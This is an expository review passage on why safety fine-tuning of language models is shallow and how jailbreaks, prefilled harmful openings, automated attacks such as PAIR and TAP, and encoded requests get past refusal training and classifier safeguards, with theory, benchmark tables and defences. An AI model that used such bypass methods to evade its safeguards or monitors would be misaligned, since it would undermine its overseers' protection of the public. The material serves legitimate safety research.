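Su and colleagues support the assumption by citing earlier experiments in which safety-trained models gave varied harmful answers to plain requests when only the sampling settings were changed. This is good evidence about those models, but it doesn't show that every form of safety training must leave such answers in place.

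Assumption 4.1 also requires irrelevant answers to be few compared with harmful and safe ones. This is hard to reconcile with its requirement that harmful answers be possible. If "possible" means any probability above zero, the softmax makes harmful answers possible, but it does the same for gibberish, which far outnumbers them. A developer can remove the gibberish with a sampling rule that discards unlikely tokens. But if the model is 98% likely to begin with a refusal, a rule that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to 95% of the total probability, can discard every harmful opening too.

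*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) instead sets a threshold above zero, counting a harmful answer only if it is probable enough to matter under a particular sampling method. Because the probability of any exact text falls exponentially with its length, the paper compares each harmful answer with a typical answer of the same length rather than using a single fixed cut-off. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) tries to derive persistence rather than assume it, by arguing that common fine-tuning objectives barely change the later parts of an answer.

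### A change to the KL penalty

Su and colleagues also proposed a remedy called E-RLHF. In ordinary RLHF, the KL penalty discourages the model from departing from the starting model's answers, even harmful ones. E-RLHF changes the penalty only for harmful prompts, where it measures the model's distance from how the starting model would answer a safer version of the prompt. The safer version might ask how to reject the request or add a reminder to follow ethical standards. Users' prompts don't need this change after training.

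The optimum is the usual tilted formula with a different starting point:

$$P^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; P_{\text{start}}(y \mid x_{\text{safe}})\; e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

Suppose the starting model writes the phishing email 60% of the time on a plain request but 10% of the time after the reminder. The reminder lowers the odds of harm from 1.5 to 0.11 before the reward has any effect, so the ideal aligned model's odds are also 13.5 times lower.

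The researchers tested E-DPO, which applies the method to DPO. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to label the harmful prompts in a public preference dataset, then put the same reminder before each one. They compared the result with ordinary DPO and with the supervised fine-tuned model they started from. They tested plain requests and ten kinds of jailbreak, using the HarmBench collection of harmful requests and 100 requests from AdvBench, an older set. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary conversations out of 10.

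| Measure | Starting model | DPO | E-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, average attack success | 44.5% | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| HarmBench, plain requests | 32.3% | 27.5% | 23.5% |
| AdvBench, average attack success | 40.1% | 28.4% | 20.9% |
| AdvBench, plain requests | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| MT-Bench | 6.3 | 6.9 | 6.7 |

E-DPO did better than DPO against every kind of jailbreak on HarmBench. On AdvBench it did better in nine of the eleven tests and tied in the other two. The loss on MT-Bench was small. Adding the reminder to harmless training prompts as well made the model less safe, so the gain depended on treating harmful prompts differently. The E-DPO model still complied with almost a quarter of HarmBench's plain requests, and TAP, an attack in which another language model rewrites the prompt, succeeded on 53% of the AdvBench requests.

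These results show that changing the target of the KL penalty helps, but they are weak evidence for the geometric argument. The tilted formula predicts the same improvement without relying on the volume of a safe zone. The researchers also tested the models with greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most likely next token. Each prompt then has only one possible answer, so the model sits at a corner of the simplex, and a model that refuses has no harmful answers in its support. The theorem, however, assumes that many harmful answers remain possible.

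Later methods have changed other parts of preference training. *BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO, which reverses any training comparison in which annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, and adds a margin in favour of safety. In the tilted formula, this widens the reward gap, whereas E-RLHF improves the starting point. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) reports that POET, a method that puts more weight on the opening tokens of an answer, raised one Mistral model's share of safe responses to AdvBench's harmful instructions from 45.2% under DPO to 82.1%. That gain came from training the model to begin its answers differently, without trying to match the number of possible harmful answers with an equally large set of safe ones.

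## Why safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer

Like POET, ordinary safety training seems to work mainly by changing how a model begins its answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared aligned models with their base models token by token and found that they differ mostly in the first few tokens of an answer. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment. If an answer begins by complying with a harmful request, an aligned model often continues to comply.

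### Where aligned and base models differ

The researchers took 330 harmful instructions from a safety benchmark called HEx-PHI and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then fed these answers to Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, and at every position $t$ they measured how far the aligned model's prediction of the next token lay from the base model's:

$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr).$$

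Here $x$ is the instruction and $y_{<t}$ is the answer before token $t$. In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

The aligned models' refusals also began in very uniform ways. Llama 2's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Such an opening is enough to make even a base model mostly safe. When the researchers supplied the first words and let the base models continue, the share of harmful answers fell steeply:

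| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When people begin a reply with a refusal, they usually continue refusing, and a base model learns that pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore achieve most of the intended effect by making a few words that open a refusal more likely.

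The same tendency to continue an opening works against safety when the opening is harmful. Llama 2's chat version almost never complied with harmful instructions alone. When researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40. Anyone who runs an open model can choose how its answers begin, and some commercial services let users do this too. Random sampling can also produce a bad opening by chance, when it picks an unusual first word.

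Qi and colleagues interpret the curve as a sign that training uses most of its KL "budget" on the first tokens. But the KL penalty applies to the answers the aligned model gives, and on these instructions nearly all of them are refusals. The aligned model almost never reaches the fiftieth token of a harmful answer, so that token hardly affects the penalty. Training could have changed the model's behaviour there while barely increasing the penalty, so the penalty can't explain why it didn't.

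### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that fine-tuning changes little beneath the surface is older than these measurements. *LIMA* (2023) named it the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. Models fine-tuned on LIMA's dataset of only 1,000 prompts, with answers in a consistent style, did well, but this was indirect evidence for the hypothesis.

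*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answer 1,000 questions, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token of the answers, given everything before it. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly matters of style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". The KL divergence again fell as the answers went on, this time on the chat model's own answers to mostly ordinary questions.

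Counting changed tokens understates how much fine-tuning changes an answer. At each position, the base model was given the text the aligned model had already written, so it was only continuing the aligned model's answer. If fine-tuning changes the first token of a hundred-token answer from "Sure" to "Sorry" and the base model then predicts the same other 99 tokens, only 1% of tokens count as changed, but the user gets a refusal instead of a phishing email.

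*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) challenged the hypothesis by fine-tuning copies of a base model on different sets of 1,000 examples. One copy was trained on LIMA's examples, and each of the others on examples of a specific task, such as school maths. The task-specific copies did far better on their tasks than the LIMA copy, so 1,000 examples can teach more than a conversational style.

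The hypothesis was too vague for such results to settle it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces "knowledge" and "format" with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task using the model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to score 72.2% on the maths dataset GSM8K. Without such programs, the base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%.

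Pretraining accounted for most of what these programs could achieve. With a randomly initialised version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, none of the tested programs scored above 1.1%. After pretraining, the best score was 67.6%, which took a program of about 5 million bits. After fine-tuning, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score only slightly, perhaps partly because the fine-tuning data included GSM8K's training problems. These lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs may achieve the same scores.

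Both sides of the argument can be right under this definition, because a short prompt can bring out much of what a base model can do, while a higher score may need a thousand examples or more. But these experiments measure how easily someone can bring out an ability, and safety training aims to make harmful abilities hard to bring out. A short program for a harmful task would be a bad sign, because an attacker would have to add very little.

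### The harm horizon

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical reason for the concentration on opening words. Suppose a grader gives every complete answer a harm score between 0 and 1. After $t$ tokens, the expected harm is

$$h_t = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \ldots, y_t],$$

the average score over all the ways the model might finish the answer. Each new token moves this value up or down, but the average movement is zero, because $h_t$ already takes every possible next token into account. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

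Young defines the harm information at position $t$ as the average squared movement, $I_t = \mathbb{E}[(h_t - h_{t-1})^2]$. It measures how much the choice of token at that position affects the outcome. The sum of the harm information over all positions equals the variance of the harm score.

Training reduces average harm by following its gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. The gradient splits into one term per position:

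$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \ln P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The covariance is over the possible next tokens. If they all lead to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and that position contributes nothing.

For example, suppose a model writes three-token answers, beginning 60% of them with "Sure" and 40% with "Sorry". The grader scores answers that begin with "Sure" as 1 and all others as 0.

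| Tokens written | Expected harm after "Sure" | Expected harm after "Sorry" | Harm information of the latest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Before the first token, expected harm is 0.6. The first token raises it by 0.4 or lowers it by 0.6, so its harm information is $0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$. If one weight sets the log-odds of "Sure", the gradient for that weight is also 0.24. Weights that affect only the second and third tokens have a gradient of zero. Training therefore makes "Sure" less likely but doesn't change what the base model would write after it.

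The harm horizon is the position after which nothing more can change the harm score, in this case the first token. Young's main theorem is that positions beyond the horizon contribute nothing to the gradient. A second result, for cases where the opening nearly determines the harm score, bounds the squared size of each position's gradient by a constant times $I_t$. When the KL penalty weight $\lambda$ is large, the ideal model's divergence from the base model at position $t$ is at most on the order of $I_t/\lambda^2$.

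A real network uses the same weights at every position, so training it to change its first token also alters its predictions for later ones. Young accepts this but argues that the later changes are unrelated to harm. If Young is right, then after a harmful opening, an aligned model's next-token probabilities should differ from the base model's, but the aligned model should be no more likely to switch to a refusal. The paper is theoretical and does not test this prediction, though other researchers could.

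### Whether standard training can go deeper

Young's conclusion that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, "regardless of optimization quality", is too strong, because the zero-gradient theorem requires an exact horizon. This means the first few tokens must determine the harm score of every answer the model could give. A softmax gives every string some probability, so those answers include ones that begin harmfully and then break off with a refusal. An exact horizon exists only if the grader scores such an answer as harshly as full compliance.

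Suppose that in the three-token example, the last token turns one in ten of the "Sure" answers into a refusal, and a more lenient grader scores those answers as harmless. The third token's harm information rises from zero to $0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.054$, so training now makes recovery more common. But training also makes "Sure" rarer, which leaves fewer answers from which the model can learn to recover. By the time "Sure" has fallen from 60% of answers to 1%, the third token's harm information is only 0.0009. The stall that Zhao and colleagues saw in reinforcement learning had a similar cause.

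The formula for ideal preference training also suggests that shallow alignment isn't always optimal. It reweights whole answers, so it determines how the ideal model would continue after a bad opening:

$$P^*(\text{rest} \mid \text{opening}) \;\propto\; P_{\text{base}}(\text{rest} \mid \text{opening})\; e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

If the reward gap is 1, as before, but breaking off now earns the higher reward, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, a base model that continues nine times in ten becomes an ideal model that continues about once in 2,450 times. When the two rewards are equal, the exponential factor cancels and the ideal model continues exactly as the base model would, which agrees with Young's theorem. So if a reward model scores recovery higher and the trained model is still shallow, training has fallen short of the optimum, probably because it almost never samples the openings from which the model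 would need to recover.

The gradient formula assumes that the model samples its own answers, so it doesn't explain supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which usually train on a fixed set. Qi and colleagues point out that people would not naturally write an answer that starts out harmful and then becomes a refusal, so supervised fine-tuning doesn't normally show a model how to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer.

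*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* adds that a base model can already continue a refusal once the first words are in place. The gradient from a training token shrinks as the model's probability for that token approaches 1, so the later words of a refusal teach the model little. The proof assumes these probabilities come arbitrarily close to 1. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. At that value, the gradient on the correct token's score is still half its maximum, so the effect should be weaker in real models than in the theorem.

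DPO also trains on harmful answers directly, because it lowers the probability of the rejected answer in each pair. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured this token by token on 200 rejected answers. Averaged over three models, standard DPO had a suppression score of 3.3 between the 20th and 100th tokens, and a staged form of DPO raised it to 9.0. Making a harmful answer's exact words unlikely doesn't guarantee a refusal, since a model could express the same content differently. However, the staged version also held up better when the researchers began the model's answers with harmful text. DPO can therefore affect the later parts of an answer, and how strongly depends on how developers run it.

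### Training a model to recover

The most direct way to deepen safety training is to include examples of the model recovering from the start of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each containing a harmful instruction, a harmful answer and a refusal, and fine-tuned Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat version on them. Half the time, the model learned to refuse from the start. The rest of the time, it saw between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer first and learned to switch to the refusal, often mid-sentence. To keep the model useful, they also mixed in ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier answers.

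| Test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens harmful | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens harmful | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the prompt | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The new model's divergence from the base model also rose on the later tokens of harmful answers. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. Safety improved most on bad openings, which the training had targeted, and less against attacks that optimise the prompt. Although the model had learned to recover from bad openings, further fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its safety training.

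These recovery examples used the ordinary next-token objective and changed only the data, although Young argues that deeper alignment requires a change of objective, not more data. The examples mattered because they trained the model to continue from harmful openings that it would almost never have produced itself.

Young's proposed objective does the same thing through a penalty. At every position, after bad openings taken from an outside source, it charges the model for failing to choose a recovery token such as "Sorry". Beyond the harm horizon, the optimum has a simple form:

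$$\text{log-odds of recovery} = \text{log-odds in the base model} + \mu\gamma^{t-1}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the strength of the penalty relative to the KL penalty, and $\gamma$, which is at most 1, sets how quickly that strength fades with depth. If the base model would choose a recovery token 1% of the time, a penalty of 5 that doesn't fade raises this to 60%. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it rises to just 1.5% at the 50th token. Stronger or more lasting penalties move the model further from the base model, which Young expects to reduce its fluency or knowledge somewhat. A model could also satisfy the penalty by writing "Sorry" and then continuing with the answer, so a developer would have to check that the rest was a refusal.

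Training recovery only near the start of an answer may not be enough. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* argues that a model tends to continue harmful text wherever it appears, even after a long refusal, and that developers should therefore train recovery throughout the answer. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) taught a small model to stop itself partway through an answer by inserting regular safety judgements into its pretraining text.

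Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, tried to calculate how deep safety training should go. They treat text generation as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, and fine-tuning as a series of shrinking adjustments to the chain's probabilities. If each adjustment is $\gamma$ times the size of the last, their theorem states that a refusal becomes permanent, to within a probability of $\delta$, after

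$$T > \frac{\ln\bigl(\delta(1-\gamma)\bigr)}{\ln \gamma} - 1$$

training steps. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, that is 65 steps.

The theorem gives a number of training steps, so it doesn't determine how many tokens deep the training should reach. Its proof also allows probabilities above 1. In the worked example, the probability of staying in the refusal state starts at 0.7 and the adjustments add about 0.81, for a total of about 1.51. Kao and colleagues rescale the probabilities in their simulations to avoid this, but not in the proof. They also assume that a model that has begun to refuse can never return to harmful text, although this is one of the things a theory of depth needs to explain.

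Their experiments provide some support for placing refusals at varied positions. Gemma 2B's average safety score was 0.35 without safety training, 0.42 after training on refusals at the start of answers, 0.46 with recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues, and 0.61 when the researchers also rotated the order of phrases within each example. But they trained on only 100 harmful instructions, and the judge was a language model with 1 billion parameters.

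Kao and colleagues also propose combining several shallow models. By their formula, a majority vote among 25 models would fail less than 1% of the time even if each model failed 19% of the time. This holds only if the models fail independently, which is unlikely when they share a base model and training data.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which could let them notice and correct a bad start. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found little sign of this in four open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity at the first token of its thinking. Given one request the model would refuse and one it would answer, the classifier could tell which was which 84% to 95% of the time.

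The thinking that followed seldom changed the outcome. When the researchers cut it off after the first fifth and sampled several final answers, the answers nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. About 74% of the passages in which a model seemed to be weighing the decision came after the outcome was settled. Turning thinking off left the usual outcome unchanged on 70% to 97% of prompts. Thinking made some models refuse more and others comply more, but made none of them better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

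An early decision can still be right, especially when a request is plainly harmful. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a Huawei study, compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. It attributed their safety to their ability to reason and reflect, but the models also differed in their training data and methods. One of the three was GPT-OSS-20B, whose decisions Ri and colleagues could usually predict before it began thinking, so its safety may depend little on deliberation.

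Two other studies looked more directly at how far into an answer safety training reaches. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trained a reasoning model with safety rewards that a program can check. On safety prompts, the model's divergence from its starting point stayed high throughout the reasoning and the answer, whereas Qi and colleagues had found that divergence dropped after the first few words. On general prompts it stayed low. This shows that training can change much more than the opening, but it doesn't show that the model would recover from a bad opening, because a model that had only learned to discuss safety at length would produce a similar pattern.

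*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave models a bad start. Most of them stopped recognising the danger in their reasoning more often than they gave an unsafe final answer. Some models therefore still gave a safe answer after unsafe reasoning, so neither the reasoning nor the answer reliably shows whether the other is safe.

A model can also continue a harmful answer while its internal activity reflects the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of answers. The model's internal activity at those tokens distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction grew clearer as the answer got longer. Activity at the answer's own tokens distinguished them much less clearly.

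## How hard deployed models are to jailbreak, compared with the theorems

A company that sells access to a model can add other defences, so how hard a product is to jailbreak depends on more than fine-tuning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has experts test such products by posing as attackers. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by December 2025 they had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, for every system they had tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

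### How long a jailbreak takes to find

The institute compared two leading systems that came out six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first, using a publicly known weakness. Jailbreaking the second required a new attack and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long. Both tests used requests about biological misuse, a subject on which developers put stronger safeguards than on most others. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

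Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the institute found that some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in a public competition. The institute thinks robustness depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into defences. It attributes the recent progress to better safety training, extra monitoring of conversations and faster repair of known weaknesses, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the fortyfold difference.

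Expert hours may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool can use computing time instead of expert time.

### What the theorems predict about cost

None of the theorems predicts how long it takes to find a jailbreak. Wolf and colleagues bound the length of a successful prompt, and Su and colleagues bound the share of trained models that an attacker can jailbreak. A search can end with a working prompt after ten minutes or a thousand hours, so longer search times neither confirm nor refute the claim that such a prompt exists.

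However, some measurements could count against the assumptions. The mixture theorem implies that most long samples of bad text will misalign a model if the evidence in them is steady enough. Testers could check this on a current model by repeating Wolf and colleagues' experiment with longer passages. Suppose each sentence carried 10 nats of evidence and the model still behaved well after 1,000 sentences. Any component of the model that wrote like those passages would need a weight below $e^{-10{,}000}$, or about $10^{-4343}$. The model could still be called a mixture, but that weight would be far too small to matter. A different kind of bad text might still misalign the model, so testers would need to try several kinds.

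Su and colleagues' bound depends on how much rewording a request can shift probability from refusals to harmful answers. A developer could measure this by phrasing one harmful request in thousands of ways and calculating the model's probability of complying with each. If even the most effective wordings barely raised that probability, and the result held across repeated training runs, the bound would guarantee very little for that training method. By contrast, no finite set of tests could disprove Dutt and colleagues' claim that the rate of harm never reaches exactly zero.

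These tests would have to use the model on its own. The institute's experts attacked whole products, and they may have spent some of their seven hours defeating monitoring systems, which the theorems about fine-tuning don't cover.

### What classifiers add to refusal training

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports how often jailbreak attempts succeed with and without classifiers, which are separate programs that read a conversation and block it if it looks harmful. In one set of attempts, 86% succeeded against a Claude model protected only by its safety training, compared with 4.4% when the company's first generation of classifiers was added. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that fine-tuning had let through. Because the test consisted of attacks, neither figure estimates how often the model fails on ordinary requests.

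*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first generation, which used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. This design increased compute use by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a version of it with three successors. They offered outside testers rewards for jailbreaks that extracted answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

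| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts per high-risk jailbreak | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 28 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 |

The probe in the last system is a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity as the model writes. It passes suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of the total, to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries had its decisions been enforced.

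The last figure in the table rests on a single jailbreak, so the improvement may be less steady than it looks. If the final system had been no better than the first, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The final system's advantage over the third could easily be chance. The real uncertainty is larger, because testers build on their earlier attempts, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds.

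The time taken to find jailbreaks does not give a clearer comparison. Four jailbreaks against the first system answered all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. The only one to do so against the second system took 100 hours. The single high-risk jailbreak against the final system took 30 hours and did not answer all eight.

Testers in the reward programme made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the programme did find one, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The programme's result therefore did not show that none existed.

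Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, ran the UK institute's automated attack against the classifiers deployed by their employer, Anthropic. On 25 harmful biology prompts, the attack evaded the classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on which of three Claude models they tested. A refusal from the model would also have passed the classifier, so these figures don't show how often the models gave harmful help.

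### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released the same underlying model in two forms in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers that block requests for potentially dangerous hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, from September, describes the same arrangement. Such a public release does not depend on fine-tuning to remove a dangerous ability, because the developer leaves the ability in the model and restricts who can use it.

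Within three days of Fable 5's release, the US government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past its safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. The government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and rated the jailbreak minor. A retrained classifier now blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

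At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it considered full robustness "probably impossible". *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests with four families of automated attack. Both models resisted most attacks, but enough succeeded that the paper warns overall averages understate the problem. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker had posted screenshots of what they described as a Fable 5 jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the screenshots did not show anyone bypassing its core safeguards.

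Such disputes are hard to settle without an agreed measure of severity. Anthropic has drafted one for hacking. It scores a jailbreak on four things, none of which follows from a theorem proving that jailbreaks exist: how much ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily they can find it.

The same draft excludes fraud without malware from the scope of Fable 5's hacking classifiers, though separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects. Cunningham and colleagues' tests concerned only weapons of mass destruction, so their results are weak evidence of how well a product would resist a request for a phishing email, where it may have to rely more on refusal training.

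### Whether an outside filter can always work

Classifiers face an impossibility result of their own. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a long computation. A standard example is to calculate

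$$2^{2^t} \bmod N,$$

the remainder when $2^{2^t}$ is divided by $N$, where $N$ is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. Everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, must square a number $t$ times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the one before.

Ball and colleagues start with a program that makes random choices as it writes innocent prompts. They use those choices to hide a puzzle that conceals a harmful instruction, while the prompt still reads like any other. They then construct a language model that recovers the puzzle from the wording, solves it and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish these prompts from innocent ones, or block them all without also blocking innocent users.

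A slower filter could solve the puzzle, but two further theorems cover slower filters too. They show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no filter with a practical running time can detect the harmful prompts. In one theorem, the attacker and the model share a secret key. In the other, the attacker uses the model's public key, much as people do to send encrypted messages. Both theorems require a model that cooperates with the attacker.

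Another theorem, by Ball and colleagues, limits filters that read a model's answers. For any model, they can construct a second model and a standard of harm such that the second model's answers are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem applies only where harm is hard to recognise, and Ball and colleagues point out that filtering is trivial otherwise. A filter can recognise a phishing email by reading it, but a subtle flaw in a long computer program may be much harder to detect.

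The result shows that certain models defeat every efficient filter, but it doesn't show that models trained in the usual way do. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, though they note that software weaknesses that once seemed contrived have led to real thefts. They also assume that the filter has no access to the model's internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues' probe reads that activity, which might reveal the instruction once the model has solved the hidden puzzle. The theorem leaves open whether a probe would succeed.

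The assumption that the filter is weaker than the model is more realistic. The larger classifier in Cunningham and colleagues' final system is a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, which guards the more capable Sonnet 4.5. Zhu and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 could read some encoded requests that Haiku 4.5 could not, and the UK institute warns that an attacker could exploit such a gap. However, encoded requests usually look strange, unlike Ball and colleagues' prompts. A cautious filter can block text it can't read, but it will also refuse some harmless users.

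### The accuracy of jailbroken answers

If a jailbreak simply undid refusal training, the model's answers would be as good as they were before that training. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, tested this on subjects where they could check the answers. They taught Llama 3.1 models to refuse harmless questions about maths or biology, either through instructions in the system prompt or through supervised fine-tuning. They also reworded school maths problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse them because of its existing safety training. They then jailbroke each model and compared its accuracy with the original model's:

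$$\text{jailbreak tax} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{original accuracy}}.$$

The formula counts only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't raise the tax. For Claude, they measured original accuracy on versions of the problems about unicorns and magic potions, which were equally odd but harmless. These were some of the results:

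| Attack | Model and task | Jailbreak tax |
|---|---|---|
| Further fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 70B, biology and school maths | Little or none |
| Many-shot | Llama 3.1 70B, biology and school maths | Little or none |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 70B, school maths | 91% |
| PAIR | Llama 3.1 70B, hardest competition maths | Over 80% |
| TAP | Llama 3.1 70B, hardest competition maths | Over 40% |
| Worst of those tested | Claude 3.5 Haiku, reworded school maths | 26% |

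PAIR, like TAP, has another language model rewrite the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter Llama originally solved 94% of the school maths problems, so a tax of 91% left it solving about 8% of the problems it answered. Attacks with similar success rates could have very different taxes. The tax did not consistently rise with harder problems or fall as models grew from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

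A large jailbreak tax, meaning a large loss of accuracy after a jailbreak, is evidence that not every jailbreak restores the original model intact. It doesn't show that refusal training damaged the model's abilities, because further fine-tuning and many-shot prompts recovered them almost in full. Many-shot jailbreaking, the attack most like the one in the mixture theorem, sometimes had a low success rate (below 20% on biology in one test), but when it worked, the answers were nearly as accurate as the original model's.

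Jailbroken models may lose accuracy mostly because of the jailbreak's wording. Zhu and colleagues added 28 jailbreaks to harmless biology and science questions, and accuracy still fell. The likely cause is that the models had to decode a disguised question or read around pages of distracting text. Refusal training is an unlikely cause, because the models could already answer these questions without a jailbreak. They also tended to lose more accuracy when the jailbreak added more text.

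This loss shrinks as models become more capable. Haiku 4.5, the least capable Claude model in the study, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. The UK institute's automated attack reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Nikolić and colleagues did not find that larger models lost less, but 19 of the 28 jailbreaks in the later study used codes, which weaker models often failed to decipher. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

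Jailbreaks still reduce performance more on tasks that need more reasoning. Averaged over the models, the tax was 21.8% on the hardest science questions and 12.0% on a biology test that relies mainly on recall. In a preliminary experiment with a multi-step task, some of the jailbreaks caused a 40% drop in performance in a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. An attacker who needs a long piece of work from a model may therefore get a worse result than one who needs a fact. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe, because the strongest attack they tested barely reduced performance.

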